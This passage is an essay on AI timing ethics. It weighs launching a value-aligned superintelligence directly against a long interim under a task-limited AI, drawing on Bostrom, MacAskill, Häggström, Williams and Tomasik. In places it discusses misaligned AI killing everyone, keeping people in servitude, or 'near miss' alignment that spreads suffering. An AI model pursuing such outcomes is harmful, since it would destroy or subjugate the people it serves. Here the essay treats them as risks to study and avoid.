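| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 2% |
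| 300 years | 1 in 17 million | 0.035% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 0.00001% |

Ord and MacAskill put safety first because a task-limited AI that prevents only AI catastrophes would not by itself make 10,000 years of reflection reasonable.

Emulation would largely remove this problem if it worked, but nobody can yet emulate a human brain. Emulated minds would have to run 2,000 times faster than biological ones to fit 10,000 years of thinking into five, and 200,000 times faster to fit in a million. Faster thinking would also help less with consent than with understanding. If a group of emulated philosophers reached a conclusion after 10,000 years of argument, billions of ordinary people would still need time to follow it before they could sensibly agree.

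A less exotic way to shorten the interim is to have AI do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing. If moral and psychological research sped up as much, the understanding that takes centuries in Bensinger's account would take decades. But weapons research would presumably speed up too, so the interim might be shorter without being any safer.

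### Quality as well as survival

The comparison between waiting and direct launch has so far given every success the same value. But an AI could act faithfully on what people valued when they launched it and still miss most of the possible good. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) therefore treat the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, multiplied by the quality of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best feasible future.

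MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a quality of 10%, figures close to his own views. Removing all the risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%), while raising quality to 100% would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk completely. With a 95% chance of survival and a quality of 5%, the ratio between the two possible gains rises to 361.

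A quality of 10% here means that the future we should expect is only as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such a low figure isn't intuitively obvious. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy, free and at peace on a restored Earth, and argue that it might still lose most of the possible value, for example because it is far too small or its people are mistaken about what makes a life go well. They think value often behaves like a product of many factors, so one bad factor can remove most of the value. A society that achieved 80% on each of ten factors would reach only about 11% of the possible total.

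Quality is easy to add to the earlier comparison. If F0 is the quality of a successful direct launch and F1 the quality of a successful launch after an interim, waiting wins when

P1 × F1 × (1 − L) > P0 × F0.

A rise in quality from 10% to 12% counts exactly as much as a rise in the chance of success from 50% to 60%. But quality may have much more room to grow. If an interim stage raised quality from 10% to 20% and left the chance of a successful launch unchanged, waiting would be worthwhile for up to about 69 years, even at a hazard of 1% a year.

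Not everyone should accept the low starting figure. Someone who mainly wants people to be free and comfortable may think that a successful direct launch would achieve 90% of what is possible. On that view, even a perfect second stage would justify losing at most a tenth of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view this easy to satisfy, since most views turn out to be demanding once technology lets people pursue them to extremes.

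MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his argument, because people may not know how to improve the quality of the long-run future. His estimates of how much an interim stage could gain are not evidence that it would achieve that gain. He also cites Trammell's argument that a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly run. If so, people who need a task-limited AI to save them may be worse than average at planning a second stage.

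MacAskill's near-term goal is "viatopia", a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society would probably have very low existential risk, many flourishing moral outlooks and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Viatopia requires more than keeping everyone alive, and the long reflection is one version of it.

### Whether reflection leads to agreement

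More moral reflection may not bring people's views closer together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, compares it to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people may disagree about what to use them for.

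Past moral progress is weak evidence that reflection will go well. People judge history by their modern values, so they naturally think it has moved in the right direction. Some changes also came more from pressure than from argument. In 1890, after the US government had pushed hard to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A single power that controlled the world's only AGI could produce agreement in the same way, so reaching a consensus during an interim would not show that the consensus was right.

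AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but Forethought doubts that this would be enough. People might choose advisers that share their assumptions, as politicians do, or refuse to act on conclusions that seem alien to them. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may be so strange that few people want to follow it. If there are none, people who start with different moral views have little reason to converge. Even two committed hedonists could disagree about which of countless possible experiences are best, and so about what to fill a galaxy with.

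Direct launch doesn't avoid these problems. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes has to reflect on their behalf, and if those wishes diverge too much, Yudkowsky's design should stop. If the designers of another system make it choose anyway, their choice of method determines the result. An interim stage at least gives people a chance to discover the disagreement before they commit themselves. They can also learn something useful without agreeing on everything, since some policy disputes, such as whether to legalise euthanasia, depend partly on the consequences people expect.

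Forethought's main reply is that a very good future may require only some people to find the right values, perhaps as few as one in a million, if they can trade with everyone else. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Partly because of arguments like this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected quality, given survival, from under 1% to between 5% and 10%. Such trades could fail if some groups make threats, or if a small group takes all the resources first. This suggests that an interim would be most useful for establishing fair rules for dividing resources and making bargains, which might take decades instead of thousands of years.

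Trade does not remove the danger that people will converge on something worse. If values deteriorate during the interim, the people who hold the new values will probably see the change as progress and not want to reverse it, so the option to reconsider will be of little use. Whether the change is for the worse depends on the standard used to judge it. Someone who wants the future to reflect what she would value after careful thought has a reason to accept the risk, but if she wants it to match her present preferences, even if she would later change her mind, she has a reason to prefer an early launch, as long as the AI would act on her preferences rather than someone else's.

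## The case that people alive now cannot afford a long wait

The argument for accepting a delay of millions of years counts everyone who might ever live. Someone with a person-affecting view doesn't count all of these possible people, and Bostrom conceded in the last part of *Astronomical Waste* that this changes the conclusion.

If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from the resources of space, Bostrom argued, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person. That would be an enormous disaster, but he put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first. If some people alive today might live that long, they have much more to lose, because they could gain billions of years of experience with greatly expanded mental powers. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below 1%,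 since technological forecasts are so often wrong. He also saw no clear reason why extra health and mental capacity should lose their value in the way that extra money does. Extra money soon stops making people much happier, and he observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means.

Living people would miss that future if an existential catastrophe prevented it, or if they died of old age just before it began. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh the two dangers against each other.

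In practice, a person-affecting view covers almost no one except the roughly eight billion people alive now. It also covers future people who will exist whatever we do, but as Bostrom pointed out, there are hardly any. A decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, so launching today would lead to different children than launching in 30 years. Nearly all of them would exist under only one of the two plans, and neither plan makes them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

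### Launching now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what the eight billion people alive now could gain and lose from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compared launching such an AI to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, and rejected the common comparison to Russian roulette.

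His simplest model allows only two choices, launching at once or never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching then raises life expectancy if

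(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as x < 1 − 40/1,400.

Launching would increase people's average remaining lifespan as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. Even at 96%, they would live an average of 56 more years, compared with 40 without a launch.

The general version also allows life to get better. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant risk, life expectancy is one divided by the risk. A person's remaining life is therefore worth q0/m0 without a launch and (1 − x) × q1/m1 with one, and launching is better if

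x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

The formula gives these limits on the chance of universal death:

| Quality of life after a successful launch | If people then live 1,400 years | If people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

The last column is for the case where ageing proves hard to cure and success adds only 20 years of life. In that case, a person who expects no other improvement should refuse any launch with more than a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

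The figure of 1,400 years is speculative. Bostrom has called it a conservative lower bound because AI might also prevent accidents and infections, but IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that he has offered no clinical evidence that people could live so long. The limit stays high even if such long lives are unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 more years and otherwise leaves them with the usual 40. They would still average 176 more years after a success, and the limit would be 77%.

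Treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 is more questionable. Bostrom admitted that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. In his more cautious models, he used an estimate from health economics that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. That would lower the limit from 97% to about 93%. If value rose only with the square root of length, the limit would be 83%.

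Some readers who discussed the paper with Bostrom online thought its 40-year baseline was too pessimistic, because medicine might extend life without superintelligence. If ordinary research could give people another 200 years, the limit would fall to 86%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it better for existing people to wait longer, but noted that such progress has been slow.

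A failed launch might also not kill everyone. Bostrom took this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, perhaps as high as 100%. One of his readers drew the opposite conclusion, because surviving a failure could be much worse than death. An AI might, for example, help a powerful few keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as a year after a success would be good, the highest tolerable chance of misalignment would drop to about 49%.

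### Twenty-four years instead of millions

The 97% limit doesn't apply directly to the two-stage plan, because the plan still ends with a launch. People who live through the interim can still get the longer life, so the loss falls on those who die before the launch.

At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. (The 40-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model corresponds to a constant risk of 2.5% a year. The actual share is lower because so many people are young.) Suppose again that direct launch has a 50% chance of success, a launch after the interim has a 60% chance, and the interim itself is safe. If the interim lasts T years, the average person alive today has a chance of

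60% × 0.9925^T

of living to see a successful launch. This falls to 50% after about 24 years. In terms of people, direct launch would bring an expected four billion of today's eight billion into the good future. After 24 years about 6.7 billion of them would still be alive, and 60% of 6.7 billion is also about four billion.

On an impersonal view, the same gain in safety would justify waiting about 167 million years. If waiting raised the chance of success only from 50% to 51%, people alive today would break even with a wait of less than three years.

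The 24-year limit is a rough estimate. People alive today will age during the interim, so a larger share of them will die each year, which makes the true limit somewhat shorter. But the calculation also leaves out the years people live while they wait, which a failed direct launch would have taken from them. If success brings 1,400 years of life, including the years lived during the wait raises the limit from 24 to about 29 years.

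The answer changes if success brings only 20 extra years. People would have 40 years left if nobody launched anything, but an average of only 30 after a direct launch with a 50% chance of success, and 36 after one with a 60% chance. The person-affecting case for hurrying therefore depends on a successful AI making life far longer or far better.

Danger during the interim shortens the limit further. A risk of 0.1% a year on top of ordinary deaths lowers the break-even point from 24 years to about 21, and a risk of 1% lowers it to about ten.

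For people alive today, an interim of 150 years is practically the same as no launch. Given Bostrom's assumptions, it would be better for them than direct launch only if direct launch were more than about 97% likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, think launching a superintelligence in the near future would almost certainly kill everyone, so they could oppose it even if they cared only about people now alive. But anyone who cares only about those people and thinks direct launch has a reasonable chance of going well has to reject an interim of centuries, however much moral understanding later generations would gain.

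### Why the old, sick and poor may want an early launch

Averaging over eight billion people hides a conflict between the old and the young. An 80-year-old woman might have a 40% chance of living another ten years, while her 20-year-old grandson is almost certain to. If a ten-year interim raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, his chance of reaching the good future rises from 50% to about 59%, but hers falls from 50% to 24%.

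Bostrom argued that people who are sick, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Sick people, like old people, may not survive until the odds improve. Poor or unhappy people lose less if the launch goes wrong and gain more if it goes well. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so he concluded that they should generally favour an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's interests equally.

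The size of the effect depends on how much extra weight the worse off receive. Suppose there is one person like the grandmother for every nine like the grandson. If everyone counts equally, the ten-year wait is better, because the average chance of reaching the good future rises from 50% to about 55%. If her interests count for a little over three times as much as his, direct launch becomes better. (This assumes that both would gain equally from a success.)

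Bostrom argued that people in poor countries are no better able to wait than people in rich ones, because their youth doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

It is less obvious that old people are worse off than young ones. An 80-year-old has few years left, but she has lived 60 years longer than her 20-year-old grandson. Bostrom thought it a mistake to count those years against her. He imagined a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a treatment, which would let whoever receives it live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the younger child has the stronger claim just because he has lived less time.

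Bostrom suggested that total length of life is a better measure, which gives the two patients equal claims. He thought this, too, would usually favour old people in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of medical progress. If life expectancy keeps rising at its recent rate, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives. But this reasoning is less secure if the interim leaves the world much as it is. If medical progress stopped, a woman who has already reached 80 could expect a longer total life than her grandson, who might still die at 40 or 60. Prioritarians who judge people by their whole lives would then have a reason to favour him.

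Bostrom called a stronger form of this thought the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but that a person who has reached that age has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. If this view is right, the case for an early launch is weaker. The extra centuries of life are worth much less, although a better quality of life would still matter. The old have little left to lose or gain, while the young might lose decades they would otherwise very probably have had. The young also count as the worse off, because they are not guaranteed to reach 70. Bostrom accepted that on this view people should wait significantly longer.

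He rejected the view because he thought it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. He cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. This is good evidence that very old people value more life, even in poor health. It doesn't show that their claim to another decade is as strong as a 20-year-old's claim to reach 30, and one can give priority to the young without thinking that life after 70 is worthless.

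### Who has to agree

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accused Bostrom of leaving out consent. He wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he accepted that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He had already introduced the problem in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), with a taxi driver who comes to a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and his two closest relatives.

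Any sane passenger would say no. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom in one respect, since he was talking about gaining more than a thousand years of life, not five minutes. But it also favors him, because Häggström's driver asks the passenger first.

Häggström also complained that Bostrom counted people's wellbeing but largely ignored their preferences. He suspected that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95%, or even 1%, and would think you were mad. He had no survey to support this, though it seems plausible. Häggström considered it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95% risk of death on people because it is supposedly good for them, even if one thinks they misunderstand their own interests.

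Bostrom told readers who raised similar objections that a surgeon can explain the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. In the same way, someone can work out which launch date would best serve people's interests without deciding who should choose it. He also expected the real decision to come from a far from ideal process, whatever philosophers thought about consent.

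Consent is also a problem for the two-stage plan. If a project uses a task-limited AI to hold back every other AI, many people will die during the wait who would have lived to see a successful direct launch. If launching requires the agreement of a majority, imposing a long interim seems to require it too. Even a majority vote might not satisfy the people with the most at stake, because the young greatly outnumber the very old and could vote for an interim that few 80-year-olds would survive.

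Häggström also objected that the paper leaves readers thinking humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can retreat, if challenged, to the modest claim that he only calculated what follows from one moral view. Bostrom did say that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also summarized its possible practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause before fully deploying it. He conceded to one critic that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications.

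### Killing most people so that a few live longer

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom wrote that the probability of doom can be treated as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. One reader applied this to the 97% limit. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The average across everyone would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now, so the launch would be an improvement in Bostrom's simplest model, even though almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

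The reader then argued that Bostrom's own gamble is worse, because the 3% of humanity who survive the atrocity could have children and rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the atrocity to a 97% chance of extinction, and anyone who rejects the atrocity should reject the gamble too. The same argument works at lower risks. A direct launch with a 50% chance of success has the same expected death toll as killing four billion people to give the other four billion a much longer life.

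Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to that level, and it leaves out things that matter, such as how benefits and losses are distributed and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. He also thought that killing people by lottery could differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the expected numbers were identical. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

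His reply about the 97% figure is fair, but his other two replies are weaker. A developer who launches an AI knowing that it will probably kill everyone is doing more than letting technology progress. And an egalitarian who prefers universal death to the survival of a few has to say that the survivors' deaths would make things better in one respect. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many consider it a serious objection to egalitarianism.

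The two-stage plan also makes some people worse off for the sake of others. In a 24-year interim, about 1.3 billion people alive today, most of them old, would die so that the rest could have a better chance. They would die of natural causes, so someone who thinks killing is much worse than failing to save can accept their deaths and still reject a dangerous launch. That position isn't open to someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors.

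### Children and the survival of humanity

People don't care only about how long they themselves will live. Bostrom acknowledged that the grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandson's sake. But the grandson might prefer an earlier launch for hers, and Bostrom guessed that such wishes roughly cancel out. (If prioritarians give extra weight to what the old want, he added, the old people's concern for the young becomes a slight reason to wait.)

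This works for a family whose members are all alive. Häggström objected that he also cares about generations not yet born, and nothing cancels that concern, because people who don't exist can't wish for an earlier launch on his behalf. A person-affecting view doesn't have to leave out such preferences. If a living woman's deepest wish is that humanity outlast her, extinction harms her by defeating that wish, at least on any person-affecting view in which what people want matters as well as how they feel.

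To test how common such wishes are, one of Bostrom's critics imagined everyone in the world becoming unable to have children but otherwise living happily until they died. He thought most politicians would call this a catastrophe, though nothing would be wrong with it on a view that counts only the wellbeing of living people. He also applied this reasoning to earlier generations. If people in 1800 had been offered a potion with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing them all, they should have drunk it according to Bostrom's simplest model, and then almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

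Other readers doubted that most people care so strongly about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, governments spend far more on present citizens than on later ones, and in one survey people did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. One reader thought that weighing the interests of the living against those of countless potential people makes everyone alive count for almost nothing. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also argues against treating decisions about AI differently from those about medicine or even war just because extinction matters so much more. It traces that way of thinking to *Astronomical Waste*. These are good reasons to think that people give future generations limited weight, but not that they give them none.

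Bostrom told his online readers that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view as the correct one, all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament" in which moral views have votes according to how plausible they are. When the journalist Steven Levy objected that extinction would also mean no more births, Bostrom said that he had been very concerned with that, but that in this paper he was asking what would be best for people who are alive now, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*.

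How much influence the person-affecting part should have depends on the weight one gives to humanity's survival. Let k be the value of humanity having a good long-term future, apart from what it does for people now alive, measured so that saving all of today's people for that future is worth 1. If a share s of them survives a safe interim, waiting is at least as good as direct launch when

60% × (s + k) ≥ 50% × (1 + k).

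If k is zero, waiting stops being worthwhile once a sixth of the people now alive have died, which takes 24 years, as calculated earlier. If k is 1, waiting is worthwhile until a third have died. If k is 5 or more, waiting is the better plan even if the interim outlasts everyone alive today. But these results depend on waiting raising the chance of success by ten percentage points. If it raises the chance only from 50% to 51%, k has to be at least 50 to justify an interim that nobody now alive would survive.

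## Suffering that continues, and whether a narrow system could relieve it

People who survive the interim can still suffer badly during it. A five-year-old could live to see a second stage that comes 24 years later, but she may spend much of the wait hungry or in pain. Many more animals than people will suffer, and nearly all of them will die before anyone launches a value-aligned AI. This seems a clear reason to hurry, but a weaker one if the later AI might ignore suffering or spread it, or if a task-limited AI could relieve much of it in the meantime.

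### Life in an unchanged world

About one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day. The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number at 811 million in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990, and the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts it at 826 million. Both figures are estimates. The Bank projects the current number from forecasts of national economies, and a new survey from Pakistan raised the Bank's estimate for one region by 21 million people.

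Poverty might not keep falling during an interim. Growth in East and South Asia produced most of the fall since 1990, and the share of people in extreme poverty has dropped by only three percentage points since 2015. More than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, according to *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler 2026). The World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless incomes per person grow faster. If the number stayed at 811 million, a 24-year interim would contain nearly 20 billion person-years of extreme poverty.

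Illness causes some of the worst human suffering. Health researchers use the term "serious health-related suffering" for the pain, distress and severe limitations that come with life-threatening or life-limiting conditions. ehospice's *Essential Palliative Care Packages* reports that 73.5 million people experienced it in 2021, four fifths of them in low- and middle-income countries. That is 74% more than in 1990, according to *Evaluating the measurement properties of the Hindi Integrated Palliative Care Outcome Scale*, a faster increase than that of the world's population. CAPC's *New Global Analysis Reveals Growing Need for Pediatric Palliative Care* reports that 10.6 million children and teenagers experienced it in 2023, 96% of them in low- and middle-income countries.

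Doctors already know how to relieve a great deal of pain, so many of these patients could feel better without a scientific breakthrough. Most poor patients lack access to someone who will treat their pain, which limits how much any new invention could help them.

Farmed animals are far more numerous. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that tens of billions live in misery each year. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams put the number of pigs killed each year in the United States alone at a hundred million. People probably kill even more fish than land animals for food, but fisheries statistics mostly record catches by weight, so estimating the number of fish requires assumptions about how much each one weighs.

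We know much less about wild animals. The essayist Brian Tomasik claims in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that most of them die painfully soon after birth. At least the early deaths follow from arithmetic. In a stable population, each pair leaves an average of two young that survive to breed, so if a pair of frogs produces 2,000 tadpoles, about 1,998 will die before breeding. But we can't infer from this whether a tadpole can feel anything, or whether the survivors' lives are good. Any estimate of a year's suffering that includes wild animals is therefore mostly a guess about which of them are conscious, and to what degree.

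### The price of a year once animals count

Williams offered a way to compare animals with people. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs is as serious as killing a million people. (If rights begin at some threshold of consciousness that pigs reach, the discount disappears.)

If each of 20 billion farmed animals (a low reading of "tens of billions") also counted for a hundredth of a person, killing them would be as bad as 200 million human deaths a year. That is more than three times the 62 million human deaths that occur. Human deaths would be the larger harm only if each animal counted for less than about a three-hundredth of a person. A hundredth may well be too much for a chicken, and nobody knows how to measure such weights. Deaths are also a poor guide to suffering, since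 a hen that spends a year in a cage and a fish that suffocates within minutes each count as one death.

Bostrom lists widespread suffering among humans and animals as one of the harms of forgoing superintelligence, but his formulas count only the length and quality of human lives. It isn't obvious how a person-affecting view could include the animals. Most of those that would suffer in the tenth year of an interim stage haven't been born yet, so they seem to be merely possible beings, like the happy people of the far future. However, many philosophers with person-affecting views accept an asymmetry: it isn't wrong to decline to have a happy child, but it is wrong to create one whose life will be nothing but agony. Someone who accepts this can disregard the happy people who would never be born because of an early catastrophe and still object to another decade of chickens being bred into misery.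 She would therefore consider a year of waiting considerably worse than someone who counts only living people would.

On an impersonal view, the suffering of farmed animals barely affects the answer, because a few decades of it are a tiny part of a future that could fill galaxies.

The animals' suffering is a cost of waiting only if the later AI would have prevented it. An AI that acts on what people value might keep the farms, because most people eat meat. More intelligence might not help either, as Tomasik points out that plenty of brilliant people know what suffering meat causes and eat it anyway. If direct launch has a 50% chance of success, and a successful AI has a 50% chance of ending the cruellest kinds of farming, a year of delay loses an expected three months of relief. (A failed launch that killed everything would end farming too, but that is a consolation only to someone who cares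 about nothing except suffering.)

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Many people already think factory farming is wrong. Williams argued that our society is probably also committing grave wrongs that hardly anyone has recognised. He called such a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious, harms people on a large scale and involves many members of society.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Like MacAskill's case for more moral reflection, it starts from the moral blind spots of nearly every past society. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet considered themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he saw no good reason to think it was so special.

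The second argument uses probability. Suppose we are 95% confident that our abortion laws are not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about our prisons and 13 other practices. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. We should then expect to be badly wrong about at least one of them, without knowing which.

A critic could object that the judgements aren't independent. If all 15 came from the same way of thinking and were right or wrong together, the chance of having made no mistake would still be 95%. Williams thought 46% was too high, partly because some errors exclude each other. For example, a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If at most one of the 15 errors could be real, the chance of having made none would fall to 25%. He also expected a full list of possible errors to be much longer.

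Avoiding one possible catastrophe can mean risking another, so it is impossible to be cautious about each issue separately. Williams wrote that if fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. But if they have no moral standing, about a million women a year who continue accidental pregnancies may be giving up their plans because their culture has taught them a false duty.

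Williams addressed his argument to people who believe in objective moral truths. Someone who doesn't can restate it as a prediction that we would be horrified by some of our practices if we understood them better and thought about them longer. This version is directly relevant to an AI designed to follow what people would value on reflection.

An unrecognised wrong makes each year of the interim worse, and Williams had in mind wrongs that harm roughly a million people a year. But it also makes a careless second stage more dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* observes that moral errors do more damage as people become more powerful, and that people who could transform whole galaxies would lose a great deal through their mistakes. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with present values could preserve and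 even lock in our blind spots.

Williams recommended faster intellectual progress and a society that can change course quickly once it discovers a mistake. He thought this would justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. As a warning, he described the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Congress passed it in 1861, but the states did not ratify it. He argued that even its pro-slavery supporters should have realised they might be wrong and kept the question open. Launching a value-aligned AI too early could have the same effect as ratifying that amendment, with less chance of repeal. His argument favours an interim in which people study animal minds, argue about ethics and keep their laws easy to change, but it counts heavily against one that merely prolongs the present.

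### Why suffering-focused views do not simply favour haste

Even someone who puts reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness may have reason to accept a long wait, because a badly chosen second stage could produce far more suffering than the wait would. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, calls the danger of suffering on a cosmic scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. Such a risk can exist even in a future that most people would consider a triumph. One of the paper's examples is a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 miserable ones.

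Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery over possible futures. A few tickets win something close to utopia, many win great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Someone with a suffering-focused view would rather remove the worst tickets than buy more. Althaus and Gloor also doubt that technology will make the future humane by default. So far, it has harmed farmed animals by making factory farming possible.

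Tomasik describes several ways a civilisation might spread suffering through space without malice. People might bring wild animals to other planets. Scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. An AI might do useful work by running huge numbers of small programs that learn from something like our own pain. He put the chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, even if humans stay in control. This estimate is his personal judgement, not based on data, and it leaves out happiness.

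Even a small chance of such a future can outweigh a long wait. Take one year of the present world's suffering as the unit, and suppose that a launch ends today's suffering whenever it comes. Waiting T years then adds T units. Let b0 be the chance that direct launch leads to a future with M units of new suffering, and b1 the same chance after an interim. If the interim itself is safe, waiting reduces total expected suffering when

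(b0 − b1) × M > T.

If waiting lowers the chance of a bad future from 2% to 1%, and that future would contain as much suffering as a million years at the present rate, a wait of up to 10,000 years is justified. If it would contain only a thousand years' worth, the limit is ten years.

Whether counting animals shortens this limit depends on what the bad future would contain. Suppose that including them makes the present ten times as bad. If the bad future would consist of suffering computer programs, M falls to a tenth, and the limit falls from 10,000 years to 1,000. But if the bad future would be full of animals too, counting them makes both the present and the future worse, and the limit stays roughly the same.

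The calculation also assumes that waiting makes the worst futures less likely, which is uncertain. Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, shares Bensinger's worry about an AI whose values are almost right, and calls such failures "near misses". An AI designed only to make paperclips would have no reason to fill space with minds like ours. An AI told to fill space with happy beings might have a slightly wrong definition of happiness and create vast numbers of beings with severe mental illnesses. In a more extreme toy example, a single sign error makes the AI minimise everything people value. An aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign made a similar error in 2016, when he called a hackers' email "legitimate" but, by his own account, meant "illegitimate". His almost correct reply helped the hackers get in, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

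Tomasik expects the danger of a near miss to be close to zero if nobody tries to align AI, to rise as AIs come closer to human values, and to fall again if researchers get the values exactly right. If today's methods are still far short of the most dangerous point, a short interim might make things worse by bringing them closer to it. A project that gave up waiting and launched an almost finished design could raise both its chance of success and its chance of causing the worst kind of failure. But Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall, because an AI with no human values would have no reservations about experimenting on conscious creatures, while a nearly aligned one might at least avoid torture.

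An interim would therefore need to include research specifically on preventing the worst outcomes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary for that. The guide also considers the deployment of powerful AI agents one of the main ways people could lock in a future of suffering, which is a reason to delay deployment until such research is done. But delay is also dangerous if cruel people could take over the task-limited AI in the meantime. As the title of *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) suggests, a superintelligent AI could also prevent such disasters, and an interim postpones that protection.

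Some suffering-focused writers, including Tomasik, doubt that keeping options open will help much by itself. He expects that if future people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most of them would use it to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. But he thinks waiting to learn more is plausibly efficient in the economic sense that those who gain could compensate those who lose. For instance, people focused on reducing suffering could stop opposing space settlement in return for strong safeguards against suffering there. An interim stage would give both sides time to make such a bargain.

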